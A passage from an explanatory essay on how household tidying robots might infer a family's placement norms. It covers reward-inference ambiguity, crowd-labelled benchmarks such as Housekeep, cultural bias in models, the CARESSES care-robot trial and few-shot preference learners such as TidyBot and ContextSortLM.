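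Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation, as a scientist normally would, doesn't solve the problem. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By that measure, the explanation that a person wants nothing and is just following a routine is about as simple as any that fits. A sensible account of the person's aims and errors is probably more complicated, because it has to specify how large each bias is and when it applies. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so simplicity can't even be used to distinguish a person's wishes from their opposite. Unlike the ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues describe, this one may remain however many environments the observer sees the person in.

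Someone who hangs the cloth at the left end of the rim every day may do it out of habit, with no wish about where it goes. A robot can't simply rule out the explanation that the person wants nothing, because for many household objects it is correct, even though it sounds absurd as an account of a whole life.

A robot that only copies the family can put cloths in the right basin without knowing why they go there. It needs the reason only when it has to do something the family hasn't shown it, such as placing a new object or coping with a blocked drain, which happens often in tidying.

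Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want and how their behaviour falls short of it. Observation alone can't supply these. People must share some of them, since they often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. So cultures may differ both in where people put things and in how they explain where others put them. A robot built with one culture's assumptions could observe another culture accurately and still misunderstand it.

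### Reactions to a breach

The robot still lacks a record of how people respond to a breach, and some researchers make such responses part of the definition of a norm. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines behaviour as normative when a community conventionally encourages it or discourages the alternative, so behaviour can be a convention without being a norm. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, count anything from imprisonment to a frown or gossip as such a response.

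Leibo and colleagues also question whether rewards are the right way to describe norms. They think people mostly act by completing a familiar pattern, as if answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" If so, a robot that works out how many points the family gives each basin is estimating numbers that nobody in the family uses. Those numbers could still be convenient for the robot, and the researchers accept that incentives affect behaviour. But a robot guided by their theory would watch who corrects whom.

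People do use reactions in this way. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, showed 200 Americans two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table while Casey looks on. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street and Darcy sees it. Participants judged how likely it was that there was a norm against the behavior in each story. Their estimates fell when they learned of the breach and rose again if the onlooker objected. When Bailey returned the tray instead, participants became more inclined to believe both that there was a norm and that Bailey wanted to return it, so the act did little to distinguish the two explanations.

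Tan and Ong also asked how people think norms work. They compared the answers with a model in which norms affect both what people want and what they do, and with simpler models. The fuller model fitted best for littering, with a correlation of 0.93, but in the tray story it did no better than a model without norms. So the evidence that people use reactions is stronger than the evidence for any particular account of how they use them. The participants also judged imagined strangers in public places, not family members.

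The same approach can help settle whether the use of the basins follows a norm or only a habit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone drops a floor cloth in the left basin. If there is a norm, someone else in the room objects or scalds the basin 80% of the time. If there is only a habit, someone does so 5% of the time, perhaps because they were about to clean it anyway. One such reaction multiplies the odds of a norm by 16 and raises its probability from 25% to about 84%. Even 10,000 correct washes could not raise it that much. If nobody reacts, the probability falls to about 7%.

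Reactions inside a family can be harder to interpret than you would expect from these numbers. Leibo and colleagues intend their theory mainly for norms between strangers who may never meet again, and note that other theories may suit families better. Relatives may let a mistake pass because they are tired, or fix it silently, as Lesley did with her partner's papers. When Mabel moved her husband's keys off the shelf, a robot would have seen a mistake and its correction, although the rule may have been hers alone. Tan and Ong treat a norm as something several people share, so the robot would have stronger evidence of a norm if her husband also moved things off that shelf.

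## Starting assumptions: crowd majorities, language models and national profiles

A robot may eventually learn to tell a norm from a habit by seeing who objects to what, but when it first arrives in a home it has seen no objections. It has to decide what to do with the shoes and the floor cloth using its prior, the assumptions it starts with. These come from people paid to say where things belong, from text and pictures on the internet, from recordings of other people's housework, or from a description of a country's customs.

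### The Housekeep crowd

*Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) uses the opinions of 372 online workers to test tidying robots. A simulated robot starts in an unfamiliar house with seven to ten loose objects, three to five of them in the wrong place. It has to work out which objects are misplaced, without being told, and put them where people would.

To find out where objects belong, the researchers hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen, along with the receptacles that the room might contain. The worker marked each receptacle as somewhere the object might lie before someone tidies up, somewhere it belongs afterwards, or somewhere it would hardly ever be. Ten workers judged each of the 4,556 combinations of object and room. A receptacle counts as correct if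 at least six of the ten said the object belonged there, which makes "correct" a majority label.

Housekeep's instructions told workers that the researchers wanted "to capture the diversity in preferences". The main score leaves out most of that diversity, because a placement that four workers chose is counted as wrong, the same as one that nobody chose. Workers also had to assume that every object was clean or fresh, so that they would be less likely to put a plate, for example, in the sink. The objects include shoes, sponges, towels and cloths, and in many homes where these go depends on what they have touched. A robot trained on these labels learns where to put a clean cloth, but not what to do with one that has just wiped the floor.

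Kant and colleagues describe the workers' instructions, training videos and hours, but not the countries they lived in, so readers cannot tell whose idea of a tidy house the benchmark contains. If most of the workers came from one or two countries, a robot could do well on the test by learning the customs of those countries.

The published figures also make the workers seem more united than they were. Kant and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. They calculated it using only the eight annotations out of ten that agreed best. If seven workers say a jar belongs in the cupboard and three say it doesn't, two of the ten picked at random agree 53% of the time. Removing two of the dissenters raises the figure to 75%. Even after this selection, agreement for about 90% of the data was only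 "fair to moderate". Workers agreed most about tools, stationery and sports equipment, and least about fruit, medicine and packaged food.

### What a perfect score means

Kant and colleagues also tested an imaginary robot that knew all the labels and the whole layout of the house. It put every object in a correct place and scored 1.00. On a more lenient score, based on the share of annotators who agree with each placement, it got 0.65 with familiar kinds of object and 0.64 with new ones. The researchers describe these as upper limits, since people don't fully agree about the correct places.

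So even when the robot does everything right, about a third of the annotators would not have said the object belonged there. Many of its placements probably had only the smallest majority that counts as correct, six votes out of ten. An average of 0.65 is possible only if at least half of the placements had exactly six votes, assuming all ten workers' answers were available.

Some of this disagreement may be less serious than it seems. The workers saw a room's name and separate pictures of its receptacles, not a whole room, so one may have imagined the counter beside the stove and another beside the door. A worker might also have left a receptacle out of the "belongs" group but not minded finding the object there. The labels are no better than a month of watching a family for telling a habit from a norm.

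The benchmark also leaves out some of the objects that people disagree about most. When Kant and colleagues set up a test house, they removed any object that had no correct receptacle in that house. If four workers would keep peaches only in the fridge, three only on the counter and three only on the table, no receptacle has a majority. A house with just those three receptacles would contain no peaches for the robot to put away.

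### Seven against three

Suppose ten annotators each describe their own home. Seven keep peaches in the fridge and three keep them on the counter. If the majority answer becomes the label, a robot that always puts peaches in the fridge gets a perfect score of 1.00 for them, although it is wrong in three of the ten homes. Learning the labels more accurately will not correct this, because the counter is a wrong answer under those labels.

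Now suppose there are ten objects and the annotators split seven to three over each. If the same three households are in the minority every time, the robot gets everything right in seven homes and everything wrong in the other three. If the disagreements are spread evenly, it gets three objects wrong in every home. Both patterns produce a score of 1.00, or 0.70 on the lenient measure, even though the robot would be useless to three families in the first case and a mild nuisance to everyone in the second.

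When the minority shares a culture, the first pattern is more likely, because one rule can decide where many objects go. A kosher household that disagrees with the majority about one pan will probably also disagree about the plates, cutlery and drying rack. Housekeep's data can't show how often this happens, because each worker judged on average only about 120 of the 4,556 combinations, too few to reconstruct how that person would arrange a home.

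Later benchmarks have avoided the majority label in different ways. Ramachandruni and Chernova score a system against each person's own arrangements, so someone with unusual habits counts as much as anyone else. *RoboTidy* (2025) uses lists that pair each object with a container. In the tidying tasks of *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a "household memory" specifies where the family's belongings go and how to sort the waste, and the robot must not disturb anything already in its place. The robot hardly needs a prior for objects the memory covers. In a real home, somebody would have to write the memory, and the robot would still need a prior for anything it left out, such as a guest's umbrella.

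### What language and vision models absorb

Some of the text a language model learns from mentions where people keep things. In 2022, Kant and colleagues tried to use what a small model called RoBERTa had learned this way. They had it add the last word to sentences such as "in the kitchen, usually you put the fork in". Its rankings of receptacles were slightly worse than random. After training on part of the crowd's answers, a system built on RoBERTa scored 0.81 out of 1 for objects it had not seen before. A much simpler system, built on fixed numerical codes for words, reached 0.76 after the same training. In that experiment, most of the robot's ability to place objects correctly came from the crowd's answers.

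Current models are far larger than earlier ones and contain much more information about households. Some newer systems, such as TidyBot, use a language model to generalise from a few of a user's examples. A model's assumptions before it has any examples depend on its training data, and researchers have begun to measure whose customs those data contain.

For models that work with pictures, the skew begins in the photographs. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examines the captions of 20 common kinds of thing in three large image collections. In one English-language collection, 15 countries accounted for 77.2% of the captions that named a location. The number of images from a country correlated with the size of its economy at 0.82. South American countries appeared in 1.8% of captions and African countries in 3.8%, although nearly a fifth of the world's people live in Africa. Most captions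 don't name a place, so the true shares could differ, but there is no obvious reason to expect the unlabelled pictures to be much more evenly distributed.

Models trained on such collections recognise household objects less well in pictures from poorer and non-Western homes. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) attributes part of the problem to labels that put culturally important objects in generic categories. Its remedy is to group objects by their function in each culture, give culturally specific things their own names and correct earlier mislabelling. This could help a tidying robot. If it labels both a Romani family's hand-washing bowl and their dish bowl as "bowl", it can't apply a placement rule that depends on the difference. But the functions would have to be quite specific, since both bowls are for washing.

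Two recent benchmarks test models on social norms, though neither covers tidying. *VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese television shows. For each clip, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro generated a norm, such as how people should greet each other at work, and a judgement of whether the characters followed it. Three annotators from the show's country then corrected these entries, changing 18% to 26% of those for the American shows and 42% to 53% for the Chinese ones.

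Part of that gap may reflect disagreement among the annotators. All three disagreed with one another on 41% of the Chinese items but only 8% of the American ones, so some of the changes to the Chinese entries may have been differences of opinion. But the second part of the study suggests that the models did know less. Varimalla and colleagues tested seven other models using only items on which the annotators had reached a consensus. These models also did worse on the Chinese clips, especially at recognising that someone had followed a norm, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

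*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries. The pictures in a pair differ in one culturally relevant detail. In an example from Japan, a guest gives a plate decorated with either four fish or three. The Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", so the plate with four fish is offensive and the plate with three is unremarkable. The model must decide whether the behaviour in each picture follows a norm, breaks one or has no particular significance, and it gets credit only if it judges both pictures in a pair correctly.

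The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, got 25.3% of the pairs right, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Models did worst on countries in the Global South, including India, Indonesia and Kenya. These models are no longer the newest, so the scores are better evidence that performance varies between countries than of what the strongest systems can do now.

Yerukola and colleagues then replaced the pictures with written descriptions to test whether the models had failed to detect the detail or to understand it. The best score rose to 45.3%, achieved by a model that had scored 22.7% with the pictures. Missing visual details therefore explained some of the errors, but even the best model still got more than half of the pairs wrong with written descriptions. By analogy, a robot could correctly identify a floor cloth in the left basin but not recognise a problem.

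This benchmark also favors majority views. The researchers kept a pair only if most of its three annotators agreed on the labels, and they discarded more than 60% of the candidates for this and other reasons, such as unconvincing pictures. A model that scored 100% would match the majority view in each country, but it might still be unable to predict the views of religious minorities or individual families.

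Yerukola and colleagues also improved one small model from 14.9% to 27.7% by training it further on 64,000 generated pictures with explanations. Pictures can teach a robot that people leave their shoes at the step in a Japanese entrance hall, but even a perfectly balanced collection of photographs would teach it much less about the two basins, since a clean basin looks the same in every country.

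### Things of a kind and things used together

A family might put a new teapot with the other pots, which groups things by kind, or next to the tea, which groups them by use. Ramachandruni and Chernova describe a user who preferred to group by use, keeping peanut butter by the bread, while someone else might put it with the other jars. A robot that has never seen either item has to assume one principle or the other.

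Psychologists study this choice by giving people three words, such as "seagull", "sky" and "dog", and asking which two go together. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, because it flies there, while Americans more often pair it with the dog, because both are animals. *When Age and Culture Interact* (Na, Huang and Park, 2017) cites a similar finding that East Asians organise knowledge by category less than Americans do, and that this difference is most evident among older people.

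The difference doesn't appear in every task or age group. Na and colleagues asked 105 Americans and 98 Chinese Singaporeans to decide quickly whether words named living things. Everyone took longer over less typical cases, such as seaweed, than over typical ones, such as a bear. Among people in their sixties and seventies, the delay was greater for Singaporeans than for Americans, but this was not true of people in their twenties. The task measures how much people rely on intuition, so it provides little evidence about the seagull and sky example, but it suggests that a cultural average may fit older people better than younger ones, even in the same household.

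Neither of these findings comes from a study of kitchens. People who pair a seagull with the sky may still keep all their pots on one shelf because the pots only fit there. Fashae and colleagues identified four reasons for placing objects, and being near related things was only one of them. The evidence from word games is a weak basis for arranging cupboards until someone compares how people in different countries arrange theirs.

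Evidence about whether an object looks right in a room has similar limits. Weigl, Pietsch and colleagues (2023), in *ORCA*, warn that an earlier set of pictures of objects in expected and unexpected places may be specific to German culture, because only Germans had rated it. For their own set, 47 German and 48 Chinese participants rated how well the object fitted the scene in 720 pictures. But when the German and Chinese research teams disagreed about whether an object was related to a scene, they replaced it until both agreed. This suits the memory experiments they had in mind, but it removes many of the cases that would show a robot's designers where the two countries differ.

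Language models don't reproduce the human pattern. Hu and colleagues gave the word test to GPT-4o, made by the American company OpenAI, and ERNIE 4.5, made by the Chinese company Baidu, running it 100 times per model in each of two languages. GPT-4o paired words by relationship more often, with an average score of 8.10 against 6.04 for ERNIE 4.5, which is the reverse of the difference between American and Chinese people.

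The language of the questions affected the two models in opposite ways, and these effects nearly cancelled out in the averages, which were 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English. ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English. Given those averages, GPT-4o must have scored about 8.9 in Chinese and 7.3 in English, a difference in the direction that the research on people would predict.

With only one model from each country, the study can't show that American models in general prefer relationships. A hundred runs of one model also aren't equivalent to a hundred people, because every run comes from the same training. Still, given these results, a company can't assume that a Chinese model will give its robot a Chinese sense of order, or that the robot will adopt a family's way of sorting things just because they speak to it in their own language.

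### Whose homes are in the training video

Robots also learn from recordings of people doing housework, and in 2026 many of these recordings came from India. In Chennai, Nagireddy Sriramyachandra uses a smartphone strapped to her head to film herself slicing mangoes, and earns just over two dollars per hour of video, according to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). Gulf News' *Workers earn by filming daily chores* reports that thousands of workers in Indian kitchens, factories and purpose-built studios film themselves doing such tasks, including arranging household items.

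This could partly offset the shortage of pictures from poorer countries. A robot in Berlin might start with assumptions about kitchens learned from recordings made in Chennai. But the people who film the chores don't necessarily choose them. The founder of Objectways, which supplies such recordings, says clients request particular activities, such as folding laundry, making coffee and preparing sandwiches (Business Today, 2026). In a studio, someone other than the worker has probably also decided where the cups go.

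Developers buy the footage mainly to teach robots how to move their hands. Robots may also learn from it where things belong, depending on how developers train them, which these reports don't cover. A recording of someone putting a cloth in a basin shows both the movement and the choice of basin, and a system that imitates the whole recording will copy both. If robots learn this way, the habits of the family in the video become part of their starting assumptions, just as the habits of Tau's remote operators in San Francisco do.

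### CARESSES and the national starting point

The starting assumptions that a robot learns from crowds, text and video are hard to inspect. CARESSES, a European and Japanese research project that began in 2017, instead wrote its robots' assumptions down. The robots were meant to help older people, mostly through conversation. *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) gives examples of questions that a robot should answer differently for different people, including how to greet someone and whether any area of the house is off-limits.

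When the robot first meets a person, it starts from what experts say about that person's cultural group. The designers drew on the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who gave countries scores from 0 to 100 on six scales. One scale, individualism, measures whether people are expected to look after only themselves and their immediate families or can rely on a wider group. The designers also added more specific information about each group's customs. As the robot gets to know the person, it replaces these assumptions with what the person tells it.

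In one scenario, written by specialists in nursing across cultures, the robot meets Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who moved to Britain when she was 20. It hugs her and asks whether she would prefer to be called Kyria Maria, a respectful form of address in Greek, and she says yes. The robot is guessing from her background, but it checks its guess about the name before relying on it, though it doesn't ask before hugging her. The specialists wrote her replies as well as the robot's questions, so the guess was bound to succeed. After 55 years in Britain, a real woman with her background might prefer to shake hands and be called Maria.

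*Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which American and Chinese participants solved a task with a robot's advice. The participants trusted the robot more, and worked with it more effectively, when it followed the norms of their own culture.

Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, tested the finished system in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Thirty-three residents completed the trial, of whom 15 identified as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese. Twelve had a robot that started with information about their culture, 11 had a robot that didn't, and ten had only their usual care. Those with a robot could use it for up to 18 hours over two weeks. Both robots adapted to the individual in the second week, but only the culturally informed one generalised from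 what it learned. For example, if a resident said they liked sumo wrestling, it would infer that they might enjoy other aspects of Japanese culture.

The table shows residents' average emotional wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot with cultural information** | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| **Robot without it** | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| **Usual care only** | 82.8 | 67.6 |

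The difference between the culturally informed robot and usual care was statistically significant, but most of it came from the decline in the group without a robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some of those residents may have been disappointed to see others get one. This was also the only one of twelve measures on which the two groups differed significantly, and with that many comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance.

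The trial found no significant difference in wellbeing between residents who used the robot with cultural information and those who used the one without it. Residents rated the informed robot only slightly higher for cultural competence, at 22.4 out of 28 against 21.3. With about a dozen people in each group, the trial could have missed a real benefit. The robots also stayed in one spot and didn't handle anyone's belongings, so the results don't show whether national profiles would help a robot tidy.

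### Stereotypes and hidden assumptions

One objection to CARESSES is that it builds stereotypes into a machine. The informed robot would start a conversation with an English resident by bringing up football or the Second World War. Some residents would enjoy that, while others might feel that the robot was responding to their nationality rather than to them. In a home, the same approach could lead a robot to rearrange someone's kitchen according to customs their grandparents gave up.

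National profiles are also poorly suited to placement rules. A score for individualism doesn't show which basin a family uses for salad. Even detailed knowledge of a custom may not show what a particular household does, since two kosher households in one building can disagree about glass bowls, and some Romani people follow none of the washing rules. A national profile is another majority label, taken from a country instead of a crowd of online workers. It would fail the same sort of household as Housekeep does, and it can't resolve a disagreement between two people who share a home.

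A robot can also make mistakes by generalising from one custom to others. If it notices two sinks, it might conclude that a family keeps kosher and start separating the meat pans from the milk pans. If the family is Romani and keeps the second sink for washing hands, the robot is right that the sinks have separate uses but has wrongly inferred the family's other customs.

Bruno and colleagues reply that their robot avoids stereotypes because it allows for general characteristics taking different forms in different people, and revises its assumptions accordingly. This works well if the person soon reveals that the robot is wrong. A resident who hates football can say so in the first minute, and a robot that assumes people take their shoes off will detect its error when somebody walks across the carpet in boots. But a robot that misclassifies the rule about the basins as a habit could go on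 doing so for months, because the residents might never break the rule.

A stronger reply is that every robot has some cultural prior. The uninformed robot in the trial had to guess how to greet people. It might bow to an English resident and ask about sumo wrestling or Bollywood films. A tidying robot that knows nothing about a family's background will also assume something about the two basins, probably that they are interchangeable. An unwritten assumption is no more neutral than a written one, and it is harder for the family to find and correct.

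This reply shows that designers can't avoid making assumptions, but it doesn't show that nationality is a good basis for them. Cultural knowledge may be more useful for deciding which rules a robot should consider than for guessing which family follows which rule. Many kosher households, many Romani families and the invented family with the floor cloth all keep two similar sinks or bowls for different purposes. A robot could learn from this that such rules exist and give them a probability of 5% in every kitchen instead of 0.1%, without guessing anybody's religion or ethnicity. With the numbers used earlier for the basins, that change alone would mean the robot needs to observe about six fewer washes.

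A robot that assumes a rule might exist usually does little harm in a home without that rule. A family that uses its basins interchangeably won't mind if the robot keeps the floor cloth out of the one where they washed the lettuce. But if another family reserves one basin for food, the robot wouldn't know which one, so when it finds the cloth hanging over the rim of a basin on its first day, it would do best to leave it there.

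## Learning one household's rules from a few examples

A robot can learn which basin is for food most quickly if someone in the family gives it examples. They might put ten things away while it watches, or type a short list. The robot then has to work out where everything else goes, including things it has never seen. Ten examples always fit more than one rule, so the robot needs extra information to choose the right one. Researchers have taken that information from other users, language models and a theory of why people put things where they do.

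### Filling the gaps from similar users

Online shops recommend products by collaborative filtering, which means predicting what one customer will like from the choices of customers with similar tastes. *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues, 2015) uses it to predict how people sort their belongings. Because homes have different shelves and boxes, the system learns whether a particular user would keep the coffee in the same container as the tea, rather than which shelf the coffee goes on.

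The input is a table with a row for every pair of objects and a column for every user. A 1 means that the user keeps the pair together, and a 0 means that the user keeps them apart. Most cells are empty because nobody rates every pair. The system fills in an empty cell with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + b(pair) + b(user) + s(pair) · t(user)

Here μ is the average of all known ratings. b(pair) is higher for pairs most people keep together, such as salt and pepper, than for pairs they usually keep apart, such as candy and vinegar. b(user) adjusts for people who group more or fewer things than average. s(pair) and t(user) are short lists of numbers that represent taste. The system multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. It chooses all these values to bring its predictions as close as possible to the known ratings.

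Suppose the average rating is 0.45, toy cars and bricks go together slightly more often than most pairs (+0.10), and this user separates things slightly more than most people (−0.05). If the pair's list is 0.5, 0 and 0.2 and the user's is 0.8, 0.3 and −0.5, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives a taste term of 0.40 + 0 − 0.10 = 0.30. The predicted rating is 0.45 + 0.10 − 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.80, so the cars and bricks probably belong in the same box.

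For a new user, the robot can fill in some ratings by looking at which objects already share a shelf, or it can ask. To limit its questions, it groups pairs of objects that people tend to treat alike and asks about one pair from each group. If nobody has rated an object, the robot uses the product categories of online shops to find similar ones. For example, it might predict whether salt goes with coffee from what the user does with pepper and coffee.

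The robot then has to use the ratings for pairs to sort objects into groups, and the ratings can conflict. Someone may want to store pasta with rice and pasta with tomato sauce, but not rice with tomato sauce. The robot searches for the division into containers that separates as few strongly linked pairs as possible.

In the first test, 15 people sorted 26 toys into up to six boxes. Some put all the building blocks together, while others separated ordinary bricks from car-shaped ones. Given a person's choices to group or separate 300 of the 325 possible pairs of toys, the system exactly reproduced that person's boxes 80% of the time, compared with 56% to 58% for methods that used the average user's answer. Given 100 pairs, it did so 55% of the time. These figures may be too high, because Abdo and colleagues expanded the 15 people into 750 artificial users by copying random parts of their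 answers, and the system seems to have had partial copies of the same person's answers when it made its predictions. The researchers also collected 37,597 ratings of grocery pairs from 1,284 people.

Collaborative filtering can serve a minority well, unlike a majority label. If the table includes enough kosher households, a new user who separates a meat pan from a milk pan will resemble them, and the system can predict that the user keeps plates and cutlery separate too. This works only if the table lists "meat pan" and "milk pan" as different objects. The system also predicts only which objects belong together. With two empty basins, it could work out that floor cloths and lettuce belong in different ones, but not that the lettuce goes on the left.

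A later version did include locations. In *Household navigation and manipulation for everyday object rearrangement tasks*, Iyer, Pal and colleagues (2023) used collaborative filtering to rank combinations of room and receptacle, then tested the system on a real robot in a mock apartment. The robot took the same mug to the kitchen for one user and to the living room for another. The system treated an object as misplaced only if its location was outside the ten most likely for that user. That is a generous allowance in a three-room apartment, and the test measures how common a placement is rather than how much anyone would mind it.

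### A tidying style in a few numbers

Knowing which objects share a shelf doesn't help much with laying a table, where everything is on the same surface and the exact positions matter. *My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) presents NeatNet, which predicts coordinates using two neural networks. The first takes the name and position of every object in a scene the user has arranged, and compresses them into a short list of numbers called the user's preference vector. The second takes that vector and a list of objects, and predicts a position for each.

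The researchers trained the two networks together to reproduce the original scene. The vector is too short to store every position, so the networks do best by storing preferences that affect many objects at once, such as whether the person is left-handed or likes things close together. NeatNet can then use the vector to arrange new objects or a different room. It handles new objects by converting their names into numbers that reflect how people use the words, so "pen" starts out close to "pencil".

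Seventy-five people, recruited through social media, spent about five minutes each arranging a dining table, an office desk and two abstract scenes in a simulator. NeatNet trained on the arrangements of 67 of them. The other eight rated NeatNet's arrangements of their scenes from 0 to 10, and could consider more than whether the positions matched their own. The average was 8.76, against 8.51 for an exact copy of the person's own arrangement. With only eight raters, that difference means little, but the ratings suggest that people don't regard their own arrangement as the only good one, or always as the best.

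Putting each object in its average position across users scored only 2.70. If half the users put a glass to the left of the plate and half to the right, the average position is on the plate. With a neutral vector in place of the user's, NeatNet scored 3.63, so most of its success came from what it had learned about the user.

### From examples to a written rule

Collaborative filtering and NeatNet both need data from many users. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model, which had already learned a lot about household items such as shirts and drawers from text. The user types a few examples of where things go, and the model turns them into a rule in plain English.

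Suppose a user puts a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. The model summarises this as light-coloured clothes in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. Given that summary and a list of new clothes, it sends black and navy socks to the closet and a white shirt to the drawer. When the researchers asked the model to place the new clothes directly from the examples, it put the black socks in the drawer and a beige shirt in the closet, which is a sensible way to store clothes but doesn't match how this user does it.

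The four examples also fit other rules. The dark shirts might belong to someone else in the house, or they might be the only ones that crease. The language model based its rule on colour because the shirts' names include their colours. Because the rule is written in words, the user can read it and object, which nobody could do with NeatNet's list of numbers.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 96 scenarios they wrote, set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario had two to five receptacles, with two examples and two new objects for each receptacle. TidyBot placed 91.2% of the new objects correctly. The same language model placed 45.6% correctly without any examples, and 97.5% when given summaries written by a person instead of its own.

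In 86 of the 96 scenarios, the correct answer involved sorting by category, such as clothes in one place and toys in another. Many scenarios used more than one criterion. Twenty-seven involved an attribute such as material or colour, and 24 involved a function, such as separating winter clothes from summer ones. TidyBot did worst on attributes, at 85.6%. All of these criteria concern what an object is or what it is for. So the 91.2% is good evidence that a language model can work out how someone sorts kinds of object, but it is no evidence about rules that depend on who last used an object or what it has touched.

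On a real robot, TidyBot put away 85.0% of 240 objects. An overhead camera found 92.5% of the objects, the robot recognised the category of 95.5% of those, and its arm succeeded with 96.2% of the recognised objects. Errors in these three steps account for all the failures, since the language model chose the right receptacle whenever the robot had the right category.

Wu and colleagues also describe two ways the summaries go wrong. Sometimes the model lists the examples instead of finding a rule. Sometimes it merges receptacles, turning "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" into "drawers". A family that typed examples for a left and a right basin could end up with a rule about "the sink".

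### Real people's shelves

Ramachandruni and Chernova tested these methods on the 432 arrangements from their 72 participants. Their benchmark, called PARSEC, covers 93 kinds of object and 15 pieces of furniture. They also built a system, ContextSortLM, for people who keep the same thing in different places at different times.

ContextSortLM first has a language model write rules for each of the person's five earlier arrangements, as TidyBot would. The five sets of rules often disagree, so the model merges them into one record that can list several acceptable places for an object. The model then uses this record and the current contents of the shelves to choose a place for each remaining object. If peanut butter has been on two shelves and the bread is now on one of them, the model can use the bread's location to choose between them.

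The table shows the share of objects each system put where the person had put them. The people were new to every system, but some systems had trained on other people's arrangements of the same furniture.

| System | What it uses from this person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **ContextSortLM** | Earlier arrangements and current shelves | 0.59 |
| **APRICOT**, without the questions it normally asks | Earlier arrangements and current shelves | 0.53 |
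| **TidyBot** | One earlier arrangement, chosen at random | 0.44 |
| **ConSOR** | Current shelves only | 0.37 |
| **Collaborative filtering** | Earlier arrangements | 0.28 |
| **NeatNet** | Earlier arrangements | 0.28 |

TidyBot's score is less than half of what it achieved on its own benchmark. Part of the drop is due to the test, which gave TidyBot one earlier arrangement instead of five because TidyBot is designed to take a single example. NeatNet and collaborative filtering had few people to learn from. But Wu and colleagues' scenarios also came from made-up rules, so there was always a neat rule to find, whereas someone stocking a fridge may not have one. Ramachandruni and Chernova found that real people are less consistent than invented characters, which would help explain the lower scores, but their finding comes from a single fridge, so it can't show how large the difference is in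 general.

A perfect score is probably impossible, since a person's earlier arrangements may not show which of two shelves they will choose today. Newer work has improved little on 0.59. Collin and Ayub (2026) reached 0.61 in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*. They also found that a small model trained only on one person's five arrangements could match ContextSortLM without a language model. All the language-model scores in these comparisons come from a 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model might do better.

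The systems were better at predicting which objects go together than which shelf they go on. The people in the study often seemed to care less about the shelf too, at least when the shelves were identical. Someone might keep all the mugs together but put them on the left shelf one day and the right shelf another. A robot that groups the mugs correctly but puts them on the wrong shelf has still done nearly everything the user wanted. The same mistake is more serious with the basins, because the robot would put the floor cloth in the one the family uses to wash salad.

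Since an exact match may be too strict a standard, the researchers also asked 108 online raters to compare four systems' arrangements with the person's earlier ones. On furniture with several kinds of surface, such as a fridge with shelves and drawers, 60.7% of raters thought ContextSortLM's arrangement matched the person's preferences perfectly, compared with 7.1% for APRICOT's. On furniture with identical shelves, APRICOT did slightly better. Raters accepted most differences but objected when a system put irrelevant things on an easily reached shelf or in a place with a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer. These objections may indicate which misplacements matter, but the raters were strangers who could only guess what would annoy the person whose fridge it was.

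### Four weighted considerations

Fashae and colleagues wanted a system that could explain its choices. They turned their four reasons for putting things in particular places into scores between 0 and 1, and combined them for a whole arrangement X:

R(X) = w₁f₁(X) + w₂f₂(X) + w₃f₃(X) + w₄f₄(X)

- *Spatial practicality*, f₁, measures how close each object is to its preferred spot. An object scores 1 ÷ (1 + distance), so it gets 1 in the right spot and 0.5 one unit away.
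- *Habitual convenience*, f₂, compares how often people use an object with how easy its receptacle is to reach. The score falls with the square of the difference.
- *Semantic coherence*, f₃, uses a number from −1 to 1 for how well two objects go together. The score falls when related objects are far apart or clashing ones are close.
- *Commonsense appropriateness*, f₄, is a language model's rating. The researchers gave GPT-4 a written description of the room and asked it how suitable each object's receptacle was.

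The weights w₁ to w₄ come from a questionnaire about how much the user cares about each consideration. A planning program then tries many sequences of placements and picks the arrangement with the highest total.

The researchers published results for four participants with ten objects each. The program chose the same receptacle as the participant for 90% and 80% of the objects in two kitchens, and for 60% and 40% in two living rooms. In both living rooms it put a cushion in a decorative bowl. However, someone could trace its mistakes to a weight or a score.

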